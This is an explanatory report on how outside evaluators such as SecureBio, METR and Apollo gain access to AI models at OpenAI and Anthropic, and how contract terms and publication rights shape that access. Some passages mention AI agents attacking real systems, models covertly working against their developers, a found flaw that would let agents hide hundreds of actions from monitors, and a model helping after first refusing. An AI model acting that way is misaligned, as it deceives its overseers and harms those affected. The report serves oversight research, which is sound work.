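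Testing much earlier might also have missed the problem. A refusal that works in one checkpoint can disappear in a later one. SecureBio asks developers for snapshots as close as possible to the release version, and for versions without filters or safety training. It needed a late checkpoint and a way to switch off the classifiers to make this finding.

### Four assessments in seven months

SecureBio had assessed three other OpenAI models that year:

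| Model | Timing in 2026 | Versions tested | Screening-evasion requests refused with classifiers off |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 2 to 9 April | Two checkpoints | 23%, in part or in full, on an older task |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Before release on 26 June | Several checkpoints and a helpful-only version | All, by the launch candidate |
| GPT-6 Astra | Before release on 3 September | Included a version without classifiers and a helpful-only version | All |
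| GPT-6.2 Astra | 26 October to 13 November | One checkpoint with different safeguards | 2.1%, then 100% |

The GPT-5.5 figure comes from a different task, so it cannot show that refusals improved between April and June. But it does show that OpenAI's models had not always refused every request of this general kind, so the pattern of refusals that GPT-6.2 Astra broke looks recent.

During its eight days with GPT-5.5, SecureBio ran knowledge and agentic tests, and three specialists with a combined 36 years of laboratory experience spent about 22 hours questioning the two checkpoints. The later checkpoint scored 52% on the Virology Capabilities Test, higher than any expert who had taken the test, although experts often answer only some of the questions. The specialists found that the model usually withheld practical details, but that an innocent-sounding explanation could weaken its refusals.

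SecureBio's access to earlier models made some questions harder to answer. It compared GPT-5.5's refusals on BioTIER with those of GPT-5.4, but only GPT-5.4 had its classifiers on, so SecureBio could not draw a clear conclusion about how well the released GPT-5.5 would refuse. It ran BioTIER on GPT-5.6 Sol only after the limited release, and found that the model refused 66% of high-risk prompts and correctly answered 99% of safe ones, according to SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*. The best models refused over 90% of the high-risk prompts. For GPT-6.2 Astra, SecureBio ran BioTIER before release and had versions with and without the classifiers.

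SecureBio therefore got better access over the year without becoming part of OpenAI. It also built a record of earlier models, which is how it knew that a refusal rate of 2.1% was a sharp change.

### Terms known in advance

SecureBio's principles for assessing models cover many of the points that an outside tester and a developer would otherwise have to negotiate. It helped develop AEF-1, and SecureBio applies that standard along with its own rules:

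- It may accept money to cover its costs, but never on condition of a particular result.
- It chooses its methods and controls the analysis in its public reports.
- Developers see the public report in advance and can ask it to remove confidential business information, but cannot remove unfavourable findings.
- It withholds hazardous biological details, and says whether the omissions materially affect its conclusions.
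- Developers may not train models on its tests.

SecureBio normally gives developers only overall scores, so that they cannot tune a model to particular questions. This can make problems harder to fix. Engineers can easily act on a refusal rate of 2.1% on a single subject, but with only an average score, they would find it much harder to fix GPT-5.5's tendency to help after refusing.

Terms agreed in advance probably make each new assessment quicker to arrange, but the evidence does not show how much time they save. SecureBio does not say when it and OpenAI began discussing GPT-6.2 Astra, or whether one contract covered several models. The four days it took to reach preliminary findings count only the time after access began, and SecureBio was already fast in April.

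Its speed could have other causes. Mueller and Donoughe (2026) explain in *SecureBio AI* that the SecureBio AI team tripled its headcount in 2025 and expanded its capacity to run several large projects at once. By October 2026, it also had tests ready to run and earlier models' results to compare against.

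## Embedded evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI: contracts and access to checkpoints

SecureBio tested a near-final version of GPT-6.2 Astra from outside OpenAI. During the same weeks, OpenAI was negotiating to let other outsiders work inside the company, where they could see models earlier in training.

On 12 September 2026, after a summer in which AI agents had attacked real systems, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to embed independent evaluators in his company. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the same day that OpenAI would match the pledge and give evaluators "employee-like access", according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). An outside biologist with that access could test a checkpoint as soon as a staff biologist could, which would remove the timing argument's main reason for hiring a biologist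 in-house.

### Who got access to what

Six days after the pledge, Anthropic named Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consulting firm Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says embedded evaluators will be able to "watch models take shape in training", follow decisions about how the company builds and releases them, and speak directly to employees. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years. Many details were still open. Accenture promised a "dedicated team" but did not say how large it would be or how long it would stay.

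Anthropic announced much more definite terms for METR on 15 October. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, METR is the only evaluator in the highest of three tiers. Evaluators in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those in the middle tier get more information and can publish without approval, though Anthropic can require redactions, which the evaluators may challenge in public. The highest tier adds employee-level access.

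OpenAI signed its agreements on 16 November, 65 days after Altman's pledge. Besides Apollo Research and METR, it chose Transluce, a research lab that evaluates AI models, and Goodfire, which studies their internal workings. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that assessors get some of the resources OpenAI's own researchers use, including checkpoints, source code and training data, depending on what each evaluation needs.

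| Evaluator | Team and length | Models, code and data | Contact with staff | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people, length not reported | Roughly what Anthropic's risk assessment teams have, except customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture | Anthropic encourages staff to share information | No veto, but narrow redactions that METR can dispute publicly |
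| Faculty at Anthropic | Not reported | Promised access comparable to an employee's | Promised | Still under discussion in October |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | Not reported | Review of one chapter of a risk report | Not reported | Needs Anthropic's approval |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Six people for four months | Selected models and checkpoints, code, training data and records of training runs | Approved staff only | Two reports, with possible redactions |
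| METR at OpenAI | Not reported | Checkpoints and records from one large training run | Not reported | Not reported |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks | Selected models, alignment tests and their results | Approved researchers | Nothing about models used only inside OpenAI |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Not reported | Model internals during training | Not reported | Some findings, though its main audience is OpenAI's researchers |

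Apollo's agreement is the most detailed of OpenAI's four. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that the team can query intermediate checkpoints and see the results of reinforcement learning runs, including the rewards and any available reasoning. OpenAI may withhold information for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical feasibility, but has agreed not to do so merely because the information is unfavourable.

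Apollo Research's *Scheming research* reports that Apollo had already assessed pre-release checkpoints of GPT-5.6 Sol. The larger change is access to training data and to records of how OpenAI intervened in training. An evaluator with that access might notice a missing dataset, like the one Anthropic accidentally left out of Claude Opus 4's training.

### No embedded biologists yet

None of OpenAI's four assessors has an announced assignment on biological or cyber misuse. The first phase covers alignment and safeguards during training and internal use:

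- Apollo will look for attempts by models to work covertly against their developers' intentions.
- METR will examine misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run.
- Transluce will assess the quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests.
- Goodfire will help monitor and debug training runs.

OpenAI had earlier set out a wider programme. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) lists four areas, including whether safeguards survive jailbreaks and prevent uplift in biology and cybersecurity. The company may have started with alignment because its agents had caused the summer's incidents, but two months after publishing the list, it had not announced an embedded assessor for misuse.

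Anthropic has a biosecurity evaluator, SecureBio, in the lowest tier. SecureBio is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report, after a pilot review of the previous report. The review checks work Anthropic has already done, which is quite different from observing a model during training. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and publication rights after the review.

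Faculty may eventually come closer. It helped build biology tests for Claude Opus 4 and is due to attack models and test their safeguards, but Accenture's announcement mentions neither biological nor cyber misuse. METR has a broad remit at Anthropic, covering the company's risks, incidents and practices, but METR says the two reviews it published that autumn were about automated research and misalignment.

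Giving an outside biologist an employee's access to a model in training would test the hiring argument most directly, but neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has yet announced such an arrangement. The alignment agreements suggest that it is feasible, since a biologist would need much the same access to checkpoints.

### What the contracts have to settle

Under the contract excerpts OpenAI published in 2025, outside testers may publish non-commercial research only after the company reviews it and approves it in writing. Confidential information includes the outputs of any model version or snapshot that is not publicly available on the planned publication date, as well as any work the tester produced using that snapshot.

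This means that results from an early checkpoint can remain confidential after the finished model comes out, because a developer never releases most of its checkpoints. In one excerpt, the duty of confidentiality ends after two years, except for trade secrets. An outsider who starts testing early may therefore have weaker publication rights than one who waits for the finished model.

That need not stop OpenAI from fixing a problem, because it receives the finding either way. It matters more to an organisation that exists partly to inform the public, and gives it a reason to keep negotiating. One of the excerpts shows that the contract terms are also confidential, which makes it harder for evaluators to learn from each other's agreements.

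The main public dispute that autumn was over publication. Amodei had said evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI had endorsed "editorial independence". But two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that, as of 5 October, both companies were still seeking strict control over publications. By 8 October, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had apparently progressed.

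Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions. It said evaluators it had worked with before controlled their methods, conclusions and publications, but it kept the right to approve reports by new firms until they had established a working relationship. OpenAI said it sought only to redact confidential information, not to approve the full text of reports, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions. Reuters relied on unnamed sources for the talks, but it also saw an existing contract that could bar publication of confidential information without the company's consent. This restriction is consistent with OpenAI's own excerpts.

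Intellectual property is difficult to separate from safety because the same fact can matter to both. For example, some architectures, or basic model designs, may let a model reason for longer while writing down fewer of its steps. A competitor would like to know how such a design works, but a safety evaluator also needs to know whether people can still monitor the model's reasoning. Anthropic does not share architecture details even with METR. A biologist testing whether a model can help grow a virus has much less need for those details.

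To prevent leaks, the companies discussed having employees observe embedded teams and barring evaluators from working at two companies at once. That ban could cause problems in biosecurity, where a developer may have few qualified groups to choose from. SecureBio worked with both Anthropic and OpenAI that autumn. METR also reached agreements with both, so any ban evidently does not cover whole organisations, though it could still apply to individuals.

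The companies and their evaluators also have to deal with conflicts of interest. More than 100 researchers signed a letter on 18 September saying that evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess and no payment that depends on their findings. According to AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*, Anthropic will pay Accenture directly, although it thinks the money should eventually come from pooled or government sources. METR takes no money from AI companies, but critics including former White House adviser David Sacks have questioned its independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff.

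thezvi cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. thezvi thinks Goodfire's assignment looks much like contract work for OpenAI. That would weaken Goodfire's value as an independent check, but a contractor can still find a fault early enough to fix it.

Security also takes time to arrange. From 21 July to 11 August, METR and another nonprofit, Redwood Research, each sent a researcher to attack OpenAI's system for monitoring its own AI agents. OpenAI had someone accompany them on site and gave them devices that they could not take away, according to Reuters' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. Such precautions can be annoying, but attackers target evaluators too. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its keys for public models and later probed its public systems,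 though it believed they had reached nothing sensitive.

### How much time the negotiations took

The autumn talks provide something the earlier evidence on contracts lacked, which is dates.

| Date in 2026 | Step | Days since the pledges |
|---|---|---|
| 12 September | Amodei and Altman make their pledges | 0 |
| 18 September | Anthropic names Faculty, with many terms unsettled | 6 |
| 22 September | OpenAI publishes its principles for outside assessment | 10 |
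| 5 October | Both companies are still seeking strict editorial control, according to Reuters' sources | 23 |
| 9 October | OpenAI says it is finalising contracts | 27 |
| 15 October | Anthropic announces METR's access | 33 |
| 16 November | OpenAI signs with four assessors | 65 |

A 65-day wait is longer than the 60 days of access that staff had in the first section's invented example, so an outsider who began negotiating when staff received their first checkpoint would still be waiting when the model was released. This is the best evidence so far that contracts can delay outsiders enough to matter.

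But 65 days is an imprecise measure of contract delay. OpenAI also had to choose assessors, decide what they would study and prepare their access, and some of the talks may have begun before Altman's pledge. Signing a contract also doesn't mean that work has started, and Apollo did not say when its pilot would begin. Faculty's six days understate the delay, because Anthropic announced the partnership before settling how it would work.

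METR had worked with both companies before, so familiarity with METR alone cannot explain why Anthropic was ready a month sooner than OpenAI. Anthropic's willingness to give up a veto over publication may have helped.

Outsiders can also lose time after the paperwork is done. When METR and Redwood investigated the Hugging Face incident, they planned to spend two days at OpenAI but needed six, over three visits. They received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps in the data. An employee with direct access to the records might have avoided that wait.

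Slow publication does not have to delay fixes. METR and Redwood published a summary of their monitoring pilot on 22 October, 72 days after the work ended, but OpenAI had already received a full 61-page report. METR and Redwood had found several new vulnerabilities, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI says it has patched all the vulnerabilities that affected its production safeguards, though METR and Redwood have not verified this.

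### First contracts and later tests

Ordinary testing continued while the companies negotiated the new arrangements. METR published its pre-deployment evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, 23 days before Anthropic announced its embedded access. SecureBio finished its work on GPT-6.2 Astra before OpenAI signed with its embedded assessors.

By then, METR had also reviewed Anthropic's risk reports in October 2025 and in March and May 2026, and a METR staff member had spent three weeks attacking the company's monitoring systems. These projects must have needed agreements too, but METR could use what it had learned about Anthropic from each one in the next.

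The cost of a contract therefore depends on whether it covers later models. Suppose, as an invented example, that a developer releases six models in a year. The first contract takes 65 days to negotiate, and agreeing the scope of each later test takes 5 days. The total is

65 + (5 × 5) = 90 days,

and 65 of those days come before the first test. If every model needed a new contract on the same scale, the total would be 6 × 65 = 390 days, which is longer than the year.

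Hiring an employee also takes time, because the company must advertise the job, interview candidates, agree a contract and often wait while the new hire works out a notice period. A fair comparison is between a new hire and a new partner, or between an experienced employee and a partner with a standing agreement, but people who argue that staff can test models earlier tend to compare an existing employee with an outsider who has not yet signed a contract.

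OpenAI's embedded assessments still involve some repeated negotiation because each begins with an agreed scope. OpenAI had only preliminarily agreed to a second METR project, on monitoring, because the scope was unsettled. Transluce's first six weeks may lead to a further assessment of about eight weeks in early 2027. An employee who notices something odd outside their current project can usually look into it without a new agreement. Employees would keep this advantage even if outsiders received every checkpoint on the same day they did.

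### Short of an employee's access

Critics of OpenAI's programme say it does not fulfil Altman's pledge. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors' access was very narrow and that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees. None can read Slack, where staff discuss their work.

If an employee who is not on the approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

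Mother Jones, whose parent company is suing OpenAI over copyright, objects that OpenAI often approves individual members of the outside teams and sets different terms for each assessor. In October, METR had proposed that independent experimenters ideally have the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee studying similar questions. OpenAI acknowledges that its agreement with METR is narrower than that. thezvi adds that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its safety practices and commitments, though he thinks the pilots are better than nothing.

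OpenAI replied to NPR that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluation and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It also said assessors can ask to speak to employees not on the approved list and request official statements about things they learn informally.

The critics are right that a six-week project with approved contacts and no access to internal messages does not meet the pledge of employee-like access. The lack of an industry standard doesn't explain the gap, because Altman had already set a standard by comparing evaluators with employees, and Anthropic came much closer to meeting it a month earlier.

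These limits would probably matter less to a biologist testing for misuse than to someone investigating a company's conduct. UK AISI found serious weaknesses in OpenAI's biological safeguards using helpful-only models, the monitor's reasoning and weekly meetings. Access to Slack might help a biologist discover, for instance, that engineers had changed a refusal setting, but the biologist would still need access to the right version of the model.

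### Informal contact and the October dismissals

Employees learn much of what they know in casual conversation. A staff biologist can ask an engineer why a score fell, or hear over lunch that a training run has changed. These conversations are difficult for an outside evaluator restricted to an approved contact list, and a dispute at OpenAI that autumn may have made employees more cautious about talking to outsiders.

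On 9 October, OpenAI confirmed that it had dismissed the safety researchers Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang the previous week. According to OpenAI's statement in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, an investigation found that they had violated clear policies on handling sensitive information. OpenAI said the breach went beyond what the three had described in an open letter, and denied dismissing anyone for raising safety concerns.

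The researchers give a different account. Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face incident. He says the company told him verbally that it was dismissing him over how he communicated with METR, but gave no details. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he wrote in a post quoted by The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He believes the real reason was his warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think.

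The Wall Street Journal's *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* reports that OpenAI suspected the three researchers of leaking information about its model designs to an outside researcher, and that its security team asked them to unlock their personal phones. Some had used disappearing messages on Signal, an encrypted messaging app, to talk to Ryan Greenblatt, then at Redwood Research. METR had contracted Greenblatt to help with the Hugging Face investigation. OpenAI says it had not approved the use of Signal, but that this was not the only reason it dismissed the three.

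Balesni says he had permission to speak to Greenblatt and had removed company secrets from the proposal he shared. Wang says OpenAI told her it was dismissing her for repeatedly accessing an executive's email, which she says she opened by mistake and reported at once. OpenAI told the Journal that it had no problem with the access itself. All three deny sharing confidential information, and Greenblatt denies leaking any to reporters. Outsiders cannot tell who is right without the evidence from OpenAI's investigation.

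The effect on other employees may not depend on the answer. Korbak says former colleagues are now afraid to talk to third parties. He has a stake in the dispute, but the fear is plausible, since staff saw OpenAI dismiss its main contact with an outside evaluator and give the public few details. Balesni says outside auditors were still negotiating over small improvements in access during his last week at OpenAI, and he asked colleagues, "Why are we having these conversations at all?"

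Korbak wants companies to write clear rules for how staff may deal with auditors. Anthropic has moved towards this by encouraging employees to share information with METR's team as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. Embedded biologists would need similar permission to talk to the engineers who train refusals and classifiers, because those engineers would have to fix any flaws the biologists found.
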